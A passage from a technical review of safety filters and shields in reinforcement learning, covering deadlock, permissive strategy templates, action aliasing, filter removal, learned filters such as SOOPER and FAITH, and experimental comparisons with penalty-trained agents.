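The ellipse shows how the remedies differ. Each change below is made on its own, with everything else as before.

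| Change | Part of the system | Effect on the trap at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $a$ from 1 to 10 | Filter | None |
| Give sideways corrections half the weight in the squared distance | Filter | The stop becomes unstable |
| Treat a circle of radius 2.1 around (2.5, 0), which covers the ellipse, as the obstacle | Filter | One unstable stop remains, at (4.6, 0) |
| Halve the nominal controller's sideways pull towards the axis | Nominal controller | The stop becomes unstable |

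The circle makes the filter more conservative by blocking safe positions beside the ellipse, yet almost every start now leads to the goal. A larger safe set never lowers the best available return, but it can lower the return of a fixed controller like this one.

The weight $p$ and the modified program of Tan and Dimarogonas change the filter, although the modified program also needs a suitable nominal controller. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames change the nominal controller and keep the filter unchanged. Changing only the nominal controller does not always prevent deadlock. Mestres, Chen and colleagues describe a non-convex obstacle that has stable stops under every nominal controller that would reach the goal without a filter. In such cases the designer has to change the filter, for instance by using a planner to choose replacement actions.

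An agent that trains with the filter on serves as the nominal controller, and it can change its behavior. Some policy steers around the ellipse, so the deadlock need not lower the best return the agent can achieve. But to find that policy, the agent must explore well beyond small random nudges, because the edge between the two unstable stops always leads back to the trap.

### Waiting for ever in a finite model

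In a finite model, an agent can deadlock by never acting. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a parcel and can either wait or deliver it. After each delivery, it returns to the corridor with the next parcel. No state is dangerous, so the most permissive safety filter allows everything, including waiting forever.

If the robot must deliver again and again, it may still wait once before each delivery, or ten times, or a thousand. A filter that allowed all these policies would have to allow one more wait after any number of waits, so it would also allow endless waiting. A filter that guarantees deliveries must cut off the waiting at some point. But a filter that cuts it off one step later also guarantees deliveries and is more permissive, so no filter that guarantees deliveries is the most permissive.

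A safety violation happens at a definite step, and a filter can block the action that makes it unavoidable. No single wait makes endless waiting unavoidable, because a delivery could still follow it.

The choice of cut-off affects the reward. Suppose each wait earns 1 because it saves energy, the two steps of a delivery round earn nothing, and $\gamma = 0.99$. By postponing its first delivery, a robot can get as close as it likes to a return of 100 but never reach it, so there is no best policy. If the filter allows at most 10 waits before each delivery, the robot's best return is about 16 short of 100. If it allows 100 waits, the shortfall is about 1.1.

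### Permissive strategies with a limit on delay

One way to get a definite filter is to require less than full permissiveness. Bernet and colleagues do this for parity games, which can express a wide range of progress requirements. A parity game gives each state a number, and a run is acceptable if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In the example, the corridor has the number 1 and the delivery point has 2.

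They prove that such a game always has a winning strategy that allows everything any memoryless winning strategy could do. A memoryless strategy chooses its move from the current state alone. They compute the permissive strategy by turning the parity game into a safety game. In the example, this means counting the steps since the last delivery and treating too high a count as a failure. A limit equal to the number of states without progress is enough, because a memoryless strategy that returns to the same state without progress could repeat that loop for ever.

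The guarantee can be weak. The robot's only memoryless winning strategy is to deliver immediately, so a filter that never lets it wait satisfies the guarantee.

Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, use a similar count for Muller games, where the outcome depends only on which states recur forever. They count how many times in a row a run has completed a losing loop, and treat a third completion as a failure. The winning side can always prevent a third completion, so this limit never makes a winnable game unwinnable. However, the safety game built from a Muller game with $n$ states can have up to $(n!)^3$ states, which is 216 for three states and 1.7 million for five.

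Bouyer and colleagues' penalty, the long-run average weight of blocked moves, gives a numerical comparison instead, but it is the same for some of these filters. If the robot's filter allows one more wait before each delivery than before the previous one, its average penalty is zero, the same as that of a filter that blocks nothing. Allowing ever more waits also requires a counter that grows without limit.

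### Strategy templates

Anand and colleagues describe a whole family of strategies with three kinds of rule on moves:

- The agent may never make a forbidden move.
- The agent may make a co-live move only finitely many times.
- If the agent keeps returning to a state where a live group starts, it must make some move from that group again and again.

For the parcel robot, the template is one live group that contains only the move to the delivery point. It permits every finite delay and excludes only endless waiting, so it describes exactly the acceptable policies.

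Templates are not always complete, because live groups can leave out some winning strategies. Suppose a robot at a crossing must reach a depot again and again. It can go there directly or through a yard, where someone else sends it either on to the depot or back to the crossing. The robot always succeeds if it tries the yard first and goes directly only after being sent back. But the template that Anand and colleagues compute excludes this strategy. The template requires the robot to take the direct route, which this strategy never does if the robot is always sent on from the yard.

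Computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than finding a single strategy. If a move becomes unavailable, the agent can often use another from the same live group without solving the game again. Designers can combine templates for several requirements by applying all their rules together, unless the rules conflict. Rules conflict, for example, when every move from some state is forbidden or co-live. The algorithm then has to recompute and can miss solutions, though in 1,400 test games it found every state from which the agent could win.

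A template describes acceptable behaviour over an endless run, so a filter that enforces it must still decide when to intervene. Anand and colleagues derive a strategy by removing all forbidden and co-live moves and alternating between the remaining moves. The parcel robot would then wait at most once before each delivery, which is safe but far stricter than the template requires.

Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, keep the co-live moves available but lower the probability of each one every time the agent uses it. They conclude that the agent almost surely uses such a move only finitely often, but their rule does not ensure this in general. If the agent keeps returning to a state and the weights of its other moves stay the same, the probability of the co-live move stays fixed until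 the agent uses it again, so the agent uses it ever more rarely but never stops. Lowering the probability at every visit, for example by half, would make their conclusion hold.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) uses templates as run-time shields for already trained policies, so that the shields enforce progress as well as safety. According to the paper, earlier work focused on safety because the most permissive shield is practical to compute for safety alone.

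## Whether a filter slows or speeds learning

An agent that trains with a filter can learn to avoid the poor replacements and deadlocks of the last two sections, as long as the filter doesn't hamper learning. Some researchers claim that a filter slows learning because it hides part of the environment and gives many different proposals the same result. Others claim that it speeds learning because an agent that doesn't keep crashing has longer runs and reaches the reward more often. The convergence theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't settle the question, since it covers what learning converges to and not how long it takes.

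Whether a filter slows or speeds learning depends mostly on how rare the reward is, whether the filter stays on after training, and whether the algorithm learns from the proposed action or the one carried out.

### Action aliasing

Suppose a robot chooses a speed and a steering angle. In its current state, any speed up to 1 is safe, and the filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The robot loses $(\text{speed} - 0.6)^2 + \text{steering}^2$ points, so its best action is to drive straight ahead at 0.6. If it proposes a speed of 1.5 and a steering angle of 0.5, the filter lowers the speed to 1 and the robot loses 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 points. It would lose the same amount if it proposed a speed of 1.1 or 4 at the same steering angle.

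Markgraf et al. use the term action aliasing when a filter maps several unsafe actions to the same safe action. If the set of safe actions is convex, every unsafe action that lies straight out from a point on the boundary, perpendicular to it, maps to that point. At a corner, a wedge of unsafe actions maps to the same point.

Aliasing causes trouble for algorithms such as TD3, which train a critic and a policy together. The critic estimates the return of each action, and the policy adjusts its action in the direction that raises the estimate. For the robot, the estimate rises as the steering angle shrinks but does not change with the proposed speed, because proposing 1.4 earns no more than proposing 1.5. The robot therefore learns to drive straight but keeps proposing 1.5, driving at 1 and losing 0.16.

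Markgraf et al. demonstrated this on a single state of a simulated drone that had to hold its position. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe, after 50 updates. With the filter, the policy's proposals never entered the safe set, and the executed action was not the best one. In practice, the critic is a neural network that smooths the sharp edge at the limit, so some slope may remain beyond it, and an inaccurate critic can therefore help the agent more than a perfect one.

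### Projection in the environment or in the policy

So far the filter has been part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem. A designer can also make the projection the last layer of the policy network. The critic then evaluates only actions the system carries out, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection when it updates the policy.

Markgraf et al. prove that the best possible return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both designs, the policy network proposes an action based on the state, the filter projects it onto a safe one, and the safe action leads to a reward and a next state, so the same network earns the same return. Both designs can also reach the same safe policies, because the projection leaves safe actions unchanged.

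The updates differ, though. With the projection in the policy, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy network with parameters $\theta$, $Q$ the critic at the action carried out, and $M$ the derivative of the projection. For the robot, $M$ keeps changes in steering and sets changes in speed to zero. The critic now does have a slope at a speed of 1, and it points towards driving slower, but multiplying by $M$ deletes it. If the filter also limited steering to 0.4, the proposal would exceed both limits, $M$ would be zero and the agent would learn nothing in that state.

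Gros and colleagues had derived $M$ as the correction that removes the bias from the update. Without it, an algorithm follows the gradient of something other than the filtered return. But an algorithm with an unbiased gradient can still stall where the return is flat. There, a small change in the robot's proposed speed has no effect on the return, so the correct gradient in that direction is zero.

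Aliasing harms learning more when the filter is treated as part of the policy than when it is treated as part of the environment. The zeros in $M$ are present whenever the filter intervenes, whereas how flat the critic is depends on its accuracy.

Where the projection is placed makes no difference for many algorithms with stochastic policies, such as A2C. These algorithms raise the probability of proposed actions that did better than expected, which they judge only from rewards and estimated state values. Both are the same wherever the projection is placed, so Markgraf et al. prove that every update is identical.

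Such algorithms need the probability of the action, and Gros and colleagues found that the obvious choice, the probability of the action carried out, fails here too. If 30% of the robot's random proposals exceed the limit of 1, then in 30% of cases it drives at exactly 1, where the probability density in the standard formula doesn't exist. The researchers instead use the probability of the proposal together with the estimated advantage of the action carried out, and prove that this gives an unbiased update.

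Random proposals can also get an agent off the flat part. If the robot's proposed speeds scatter around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of them fall below 1, and the agent can notice that these did better. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost none fall below 1.

### Penalising the size of the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the correction:

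$$h = w\,\lVert a - a_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the proposal, $a_{\text{safe}}$ the action carried out and $w$ a weight. With $w = 1$, the robot pays 0.25 for proposing a speed of 1.5 and 0.04 for 1.2, so the estimated return now slopes towards the limit.

Penalizing an agent when the filter alters its actions does not lower the best possible return under that filter, because a policy that the filter never alters can achieve that return without incurring the penalty. However, as with penalties for failures, a heavy weight can keep an agent that explores with random noise further from the safety limit than necessary.

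If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't help, because $M$ is still zero in the direction that matters. Earlier work therefore added the squared correction directly to the proposal's training loss. This brings the proposal to the limit but not inside the safe set, because the pull fades as the correction shrinks. Markgraf et al. suggest training another critic to estimate the sum of future penalties from each proposal. If driving at the limit makes later corrections likely, this estimate keeps falling as the robot slows further, so the pull continues inside the safe set.

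The comparison used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering a point mass around three obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. The table gives the mean return with TD3 over seven training runs, where closer to zero is better. For methods with a penalty, it shows the best result from four penalty weights.

| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, loss on the correction | In policy, penalty critic |
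|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without any remedy, placing the projection in the policy was clearly worse than placing it in the environment on three of the four tasks, where some runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment version on every task, but training took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long because differentiating through the projection is slow. The comparison also favours methods that have a weight, because the best weight was chosen afterwards.

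The reward penalty was less dependable than its popularity suggests. It lowered TD3's return at every weight on the pendulum and in the building. In the building, a weight of 1 cut corrections per episode from 17 to zero but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, so an agent that never triggers its filter may be too cautious.

Aliasing was worst with A2C on the pendulum. The unmodified agent needed 170 corrections per episode and had a return of −177. Adding the squared correction to the training loss raised the return to between −7 and −8 at all four weights, while the reward penalty gave returns from −25 to −156. On the obstacle task, the unmodified agent did best. A reward penalty with a weight of 1 increased its corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered its return from −19.5 to −50.2. The best route on this task runs along the limit, so the penalty works against the task.

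All of these agents trained with a filter, so the experiments show how to learn through a projection but not whether an agent would have learned faster without a filter.

### When a filter saves time

Aliasing doesn't arise with a preemptive shield, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Removing them is easy when there are only a few actions, but in continuous control the set of safe actions must have a simple enough shape to sample from.

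In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that tracked every position the agent might be in. The shield needed to know which moves were possible, but not how likely they were. The researchers tested it on six grid tasks in which the agent saw only part of its surroundings and got most of its reward at the end.

In one task, the agent had to cross a grid with hidden obstacles. An agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, so it rarely saw the reward. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps on average. A learning agent starts out close to random, so the shielded one had rewards to learn from almost from the start. In another task, the unshielded agent settled in a corner where a moving robot couldn't reach it. Its average reward was −100, while the best policy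 would have earned 991.

Agents that could see the whole grid learned the best policy quickly even without a shield. In a task where collisions were rare, the shield seldom blocked anything and hardly helped. Random movement reached the goal in 8% of runs with the shield and 1% without, still too few to learn much from. The shield also blocked dead ends, states from which the agent could no longer reach the goal. A pure safety filter would not do this, so part of the gain came from the designers' knowledge of the task.

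Filters can also save training steps in continuous control, where aliasing does occur. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The filter planned 20 steps ahead. They kept it on during training, added a penalty to the reward for the size of each correction, and started every episode in a state for which the filter could find a safe plan. The comparison agents trained without the filter, some with a penalty for breaking the limits. After training, all agents flew with the filter on.

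The fastest-learning filtered agent reached 80% of its final return in about a seventh of the training steps that the fastest unfiltered agent needed. It broke the limits in 0.2% of training steps, compared with at least 67% for the unfiltered agents. However, each of its steps took about five times as long to compute. The unfiltered agent needed only 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200, so the filtered agent took more computing time to reach that level. The saving in steps would matter more on a physical robot, where computing time doesn't mainly determine how long a step takes.

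Only part of the faster learning comes from the filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the changes separately, starting from recoverable states considerably improved convergence by itself.

The gain in final reward was small. The best filtered agent had a return of 214 out of a possible 250. The best unfiltered agent, which was trained with a penalty, had 210, a gap well within the variation between flights. Without the penalty, the unfiltered agent had 200. In five flights with a real drone, the agent trained with the filter reached 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for unfiltered training with a penalty and 264 without one. Most of the advantage in reward disappears once the unfiltered agent is penalized for breaking the limits.

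### Taking the filter away

A designer may want to remove the filter after training because it is conservative or too slow. The same drone experiment shows that removing it can have very bad results. The table gives the mean return of some of the agents in simulation.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
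| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small weight on corrections, the agent relied on the filter to fly the drone. With a large weight, it could fly just as well on average without the filter, though results varied widely at a weight of 10. Every agent broke the limits once the filter was removed. The agents trained without a filter got more reward when they flew without one, partly because the figure-eight extended slightly beyond the position limits, so breaking the limits increased the reward. They also lost reward when the filter was turned on, as in the robot games of Wu and colleagues. The next section covers a similar test by Zhang and colleagues on a humanoid robot.

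Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues found the same dependence in two-player Snake, a discrete task (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Each time the snake approached a crossing, their shield computed the risk of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocked moves whose risk was above a threshold. Some agents also received a −100 penalty for each blocked move. All agents trained for 270,000 steps, and those with a shield earned more reward during training. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training, in the version that rewarded risky play. The test shield always had a threshold of 1%.

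| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, threshold 1%, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, threshold 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in the test, all four agents did about equally well, and the differences could be chance. Without one, the agent that had trained unprotected was clearly the best. It had crashed often enough to learn what to avoid, while the others never experienced the bad results of blocked moves. Using penalties to tell the agent which moves the shield had blocked closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from because they fall on moves that might only cause a collision later.

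Carr and colleagues had better results when they removed the shield gradually. They trained agents with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then either removed it for the remaining 4,000 or applied it with a probability that fell slowly to zero. Averaged over the six tasks, agents that never had a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 training episodes, compared with 1,867 for sudden removal and 27 for gradual removal. After training, the counts were 1,023, 502 and 5, respectively. Only the agents that kept the shield had no violations.

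The main difference from the Snake experiment is that these agents kept learning while the protection was gradually reduced. They had already found the goal by then, so they had a good policy to preserve, and they experienced the consequences of their mistakes a few at a time. If even a few failures are too many, though, the designer has to leave the filter on, and the agent's performance without it doesn't matter.

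### Filters that must learn what is safe

All the filters in these experiments came with a model. A filter that has to learn its model from the agent's own experience gets no data about the actions it blocks, so a safe action that looks risky at the start may look risky forever.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies shielding in finite models where the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The method estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield as the ranges narrow. In the paper's example, the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the designer tolerates 20%. A robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and allows it.

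Suppose an action's true risk is 5%, the limit is again 20%, and the same state offers another action already known to be safe. With the Hoeffding bound, one of the methods Brorholt and colleagues use to compute the ranges, the upper end of a 95% range typically falls below the limit after about 82 trials. A robust shield never permits those trials. An optimistic shield permits them immediately, but it also permits an action with a true risk of 40%, and typically needs about 47 trials, including about 19 failures, before it blocks that action.

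*Robust Shielding*, described earlier, runs its trials in a simulator, so they harm nobody. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the agent has to collect its data by acting from the initial state, so the trials have to be reasonably safe. Besides optimism, they consider the usual random exploration. Neither option removes the trade-off, because each probability has its own range and the agent learns nothing about one action from trying another.

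Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, get around this by assuming that similar states and actions have similar effects. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, which may come from old data or a simulator, and learns a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. At each step the filter adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take the proposed action and then hand over to the cautious policy. The agent's action goes ahead if

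$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost up to step $t$, $Q_c$ the pessimistic estimate and $d$ the cost budget. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. The pessimistic estimate includes an extra charge wherever the model is uncertain.

For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and $\gamma^t$ is 0.9. If an action has an expected cost of 5 and an uncertainty penalty of 3, the total is $4 + 0.9 \times 8 = 11.2$, which is over the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. Once data from nearby states have reduced the penalty to 1, the total is 9.4 and the action is allowed, without the agent having had to try it first.

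The agent does its riskier exploring inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the filter would have intervened, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the filter whenever it can safely earn more by keeping control. A bonus for uncertain regions also draws it to places where new data would help most.

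Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode stays within the budget. They also prove that the set of policies the filter permits grows until it matches the true limit, and they bound the total reward lost during training, whereas earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy. In their experiments on standard benchmarks and on hardware, SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than other safe-exploration methods. The proofs assume that the system changes smoothly, with known bounds on how fast, and that the agent starts with a policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial data. The agent needs this policy to fall back on while it gathers its first data.

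## How filtered and penalty-trained agents compare in reward

Most of the experiments so far compared filtered agents with unfiltered ones or with each other. A designer choosing between a filter and a penalty needs to know which agent earns more reward when both are equally safe. Few studies test this directly, and their results depend heavily on how many safe actions the filter blocks and how carefully the researchers tuned the penalty.

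### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of reward requires agents that are equally safe, since an agent that accepts some risk, like the delivery robot on its shortcut, can earn more than any agent that never fails. It also requires many test runs, because a short record without failures is weak evidence of safety.

The penalty-trained agent should be tested with several weights or budgets, since a single weight may be far too small or too large. The same applies to Lagrangian methods, whose trade-off between return and safety depends on settings such as the multiplier's starting value (*SHAPO*, 2026).

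The filtered and penalty-trained agents should get the same amount of training, including any training of the filter. The comparison by Oh and colleagues left out the filter's training.

The comparison also needs two reference returns, an unfiltered agent's return and the safe optimum. The safe optimum is rarely known, so some researchers use a substitute. For example, Brorholt and colleagues compare their learned shield with one built from the true probabilities.

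### A test with a known optimum

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, FAITH, on a problem simple enough for the safe optimum to be known. FAITH learns its filter from experience, without a model of the dynamics. The designer supplies a harm function $h(s)$, which is positive in unsafe states and larger for worse violations. A neural network, the safety critic, then estimates the worst harm that will still occur after an action if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on:

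$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An action is safe if this value is zero or less. A second network, the backup actor, learns which action $a'$ has the lowest value.

A third network is the filter itself. It receives the state and the proposed action $a$ and outputs a corrected action $\tilde a$. Its training minimises

$$\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\{0,\; Q_h(s,\tilde a) + \delta\}$$

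where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ grows during training. Suppose the margin is zero, the proposed action has a predicted harm of 0.1, and a change of 0.5 would remove it. With $\lambda = 1$, leaving the action alone scores 0.1 and changing it scores 0.25, so the filter lets the unsafe action through. With $\lambda = 100$, leaving it alone scores 10, so the filter makes the change. If every action is unsafe, a large $\lambda$ makes the filter choose one close to the least harmful.

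The task policy trains on the ordinary reward with the filter in place, as the theorem of Oh and colleagues requires.

The test problem is a double integrator, in which the agent controls the acceleration of an object on a line. The object must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. The best safe policy therefore moves to the limit as fast as it can while still being able to stop there. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and evaluated it on 4,096 runs. The table excludes 350 of these runs, in which the object started too fast and too close to the limit to stop in time.

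| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical safe optimum | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained through an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, policy trained without the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| Policy trained through a simplified barrier filter, strict setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained through a simplified barrier filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |
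| FAITH with a quarter of the final $\lambda$ | −208.23 | 0.01% |

FAITH lost 1.27 points (0.6%) against the safe optimum, while the strict version of the simplified filter lost 22 points (10%). The simplified filter assumes the agent can set the object's speed directly, so it ignores the limit on acceleration. If its barrier is the distance left, it caps the speed at a fixed multiple of that distance. At a distance of 0.5, the strict multiple of 0.5 allows a speed of 0.25, although the object could stop from a speed of 1. The loose multiple of 3 allows a speed of 1.5, which is too fast to stop.

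Without the known optimum, −187.46 would look like the best result in the table, although only violations make it possible.

The comparison also included agents that learned safety through their training objective. A Lagrangian method varied widely across its three training runs, and a method that alternates between improving reward and reducing violations crossed the limit. Agents with fixed penalties showed the usual tradeoff between return and safety. FAITH had the highest return of the methods that stayed safe. From the 350 hopeless starts, an agent trained with a penalty weight of 100 kept average peak harm as low as FAITH did.

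### From a simulated car to a humanoid robot

Zhang and colleagues also tested FAITH on Safety Gymnasium's Circle driving task, which Oh and colleagues had used. FAITH had an average return of 19.20 and no violations. Every baseline had some violations, so the test doesn't show how much reward a penalty-trained agent would have earned with none.

The effect of training with the filter is much clearer. On the car task, the return fell from 19.20 to 8.96, a loss of 53%, when the policy trained without the filter and received it afterwards, with the filter learned by the same method. On the double integrator, the same change reduced the return by only about 10 points, or 4%. A new policy trained from scratch through FAITH's finished filter earned 18.46 on the car task, close to the original 19.20, which supports the idea of building a filter once and reusing it.

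The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to follow a commanded walking speed and keep every part of its body out of protected areas that represented people. In a second task, a push at the start of each run threw the robot off balance. Entering a protected area counted as unsafe, but falling did not. The simplified filter limited the commanded walking speed, and a higher setting loosens the filter.

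| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simplified filter, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Simplified filter, setting 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Simplified filter, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Simplified filter, setting 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
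| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and was as safe as the two strictest versions of the simplified filter, which earned 8% to 11% less. It was only slightly better than the simplified filter at setting 1, which had almost the same return and 12 unsafe runs in 4,096, against about 2 for FAITH. The comparison also favours FAITH, because its policy was trained with its filter in place, while the simplified filter corrected a policy trained without one.

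When the robot was pushed, FAITH earned 35% less return than the unfiltered policy. Compared with the simplified filter at setting 0, it had 38 more safe runs out of 4,096 but earned 31% less. The robot had learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear. FAITH gives safety strict priority, so it accepts any loss of reward for even a small gain in safety. A designer who also wanted the robot to stay on its feet might prefer the simplified filter. The highest return possible without safety violations is unknown for this task, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better filter could avoid.

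Zhang and colleagues left penalty-trained and Lagrangian agents out of the humanoid tests, saying in a footnote that these agents performed poorly. They gave no numbers for them, so the 97% figure can't show how filters and penalties compare on a humanoid. They also demonstrated FAITH on a physical humanoid, without measurements of safety or return.

### Penalties against four kinds of filter

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares agents with two penalty weights, two constrained methods and four filters. Ten agents were trained with each method, and each agent then completed 1,000 test runs. In one task, a vehicle was meant to follow a winding path that extended 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre, but it had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the other, a drone was meant to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not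 allowed to cross.

The paper's own filter uses a backup policy to judge safety, like the filters that Kim and colleagues compared. In one version, reinforcement learning trains the backup policy to reach a small safe set quickly, and in the other it is a conventional controller. The task policy trains through the filter in both versions. The table gives the average distance from the planned path (lower is better), excluding the best quarter and the worst quarter of training runs.

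| Method | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe runs | Loop: position error | Loop: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Barrier filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
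| Paper's filter, conventional backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Paper's filter, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

In the lane, the agent with the large penalty never failed and had a sideways error of 1.11 metres, compared with 1.75 metres with the barrier filter. Supporters of learned safety expect this result because that filter's safe set was too small. On the loop, the same kind of agent tracked the path better than three of the four filters. It broke the ceiling limit in 0.1% of runs, by at most 4 millimetres.

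With the learned backup policy, the filtered agent had about half the error of the penalty-trained agent on both tasks. On the lane task, its error was fairly close to the lowest possible for a vehicle that always stays in the lane. The path lies up to 0.7 metres outside the lane, so any such vehicle has an error of at least about 0.35 metres. The agents that often left the lane tracked the path no better than this filtered agent.

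The paper tested penalty weights of 1 and 1,000. At the top of the winding path, a vehicle that stays in the lane loses about 7.6 points of tracking reward per step. A penalty of 1 per step is therefore too small to keep it in the lane, while a penalty of 1,000 is more than a hundred times the loss. A weight between the two, such as 50, might have produced a safe agent that kept closer to the path, but the paper didn't test one.

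The filters also had advantages over the penalty-trained agents. They used the exact equations of motion, and the learned backup policy trained for 3 million steps in the lane and 5 million on the loop, compared with 1 million and 1.5 million for the task policies. The model predictive shield was at a disadvantage because its task policy trained without it. In a further test on the drone, adding the paper's filter only after training kept every run safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse. When the researchers trained with the filter and then removed it, no run was safe.

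### When the filter's model is wrong

A penalty-trained agent can be both safer and better rewarded than a filtered one if the filter relies on a poor model. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) built a filter from 10,000 random steps. The filter expands the state into a longer list of features and uses a linear model to predict how they change. It allows commands whose predicted state meets a barrier condition, with a margin for prediction error. If no command meets the condition, the filter accepts one that breaks it.

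They compared this filter with a penalty of 1 per violation, a Lagrangian method and an agent with no safety mechanism, each trained three times. The table gives the return, followed by the share of steps that broke the limit.

| Task | Filter | Penalty | Lagrangian | No safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 88.6 (0%) | 54.4 (21.8%) | 34.0 (20.4%) | 88.5 (23.0%) |
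| Cart following a path | 97.0 (0%) | 89.3 (18.3%) | 20.8 (33.2%) | 95.6 (35.0%) |
| Drone hovering | 195.5 (0.4%) | 195.3 (0.3%) | 196.3 (0.5%) | 196.0 (0.6%) |
| Drone following a path | 170.6 (0.4%) | 192.7 (0.7%) | 194.3 (1.5%) | 195.8 (12.5%) |
| Walking robot with a speed limit | 2,607 (37.0%) | 2,826 (13.1%) | 2,801 (3.3%) | 3,803 (77.8%) |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 2,290 (82.8%) | 7,267 (97.8%) | 6,781 (97.7%) | 7,741 (97.9%) |

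The penalty-trained or Lagrangian agent earned more reward than the filtered agent in seven of the twelve comparisons. In five of those seven, it also broke the limit more often, though only slightly for the hovering drone. The two exceptions were both on the walking robot, where the Lagrangian agent earned 7% more and broke the limit in 3.3% of steps, compared with 37.0% for the filtered agent.

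Kushwaha and Biron attribute the failure to the linear model, which poorly predicts the abrupt change in the robot's speed when a foot hits the ground. The margin for prediction error was 0.698 on the walking robot, compared with 0.0009 on the cart. With a large margin, the filter often finds no acceptable command, and once the robot is too fast, the filter's condition can become so weak that every command passes. With the filter, the running robot earned 70% less return than without it and still broke the limit in 83% of steps.

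Tuning the filter didn't solve the problem. Kushwaha and Biron tried two stricter values of the setting that controls how fast the barrier may fall, with one training run each on the walking robot. With one value, the return fell to about 26 because the filter overrode the agent in 85% of steps. With the other, the condition was so strict that the filter could rarely enforce it, and the agent earned a return of 3,405 but broke the limit in 84.5% of steps.

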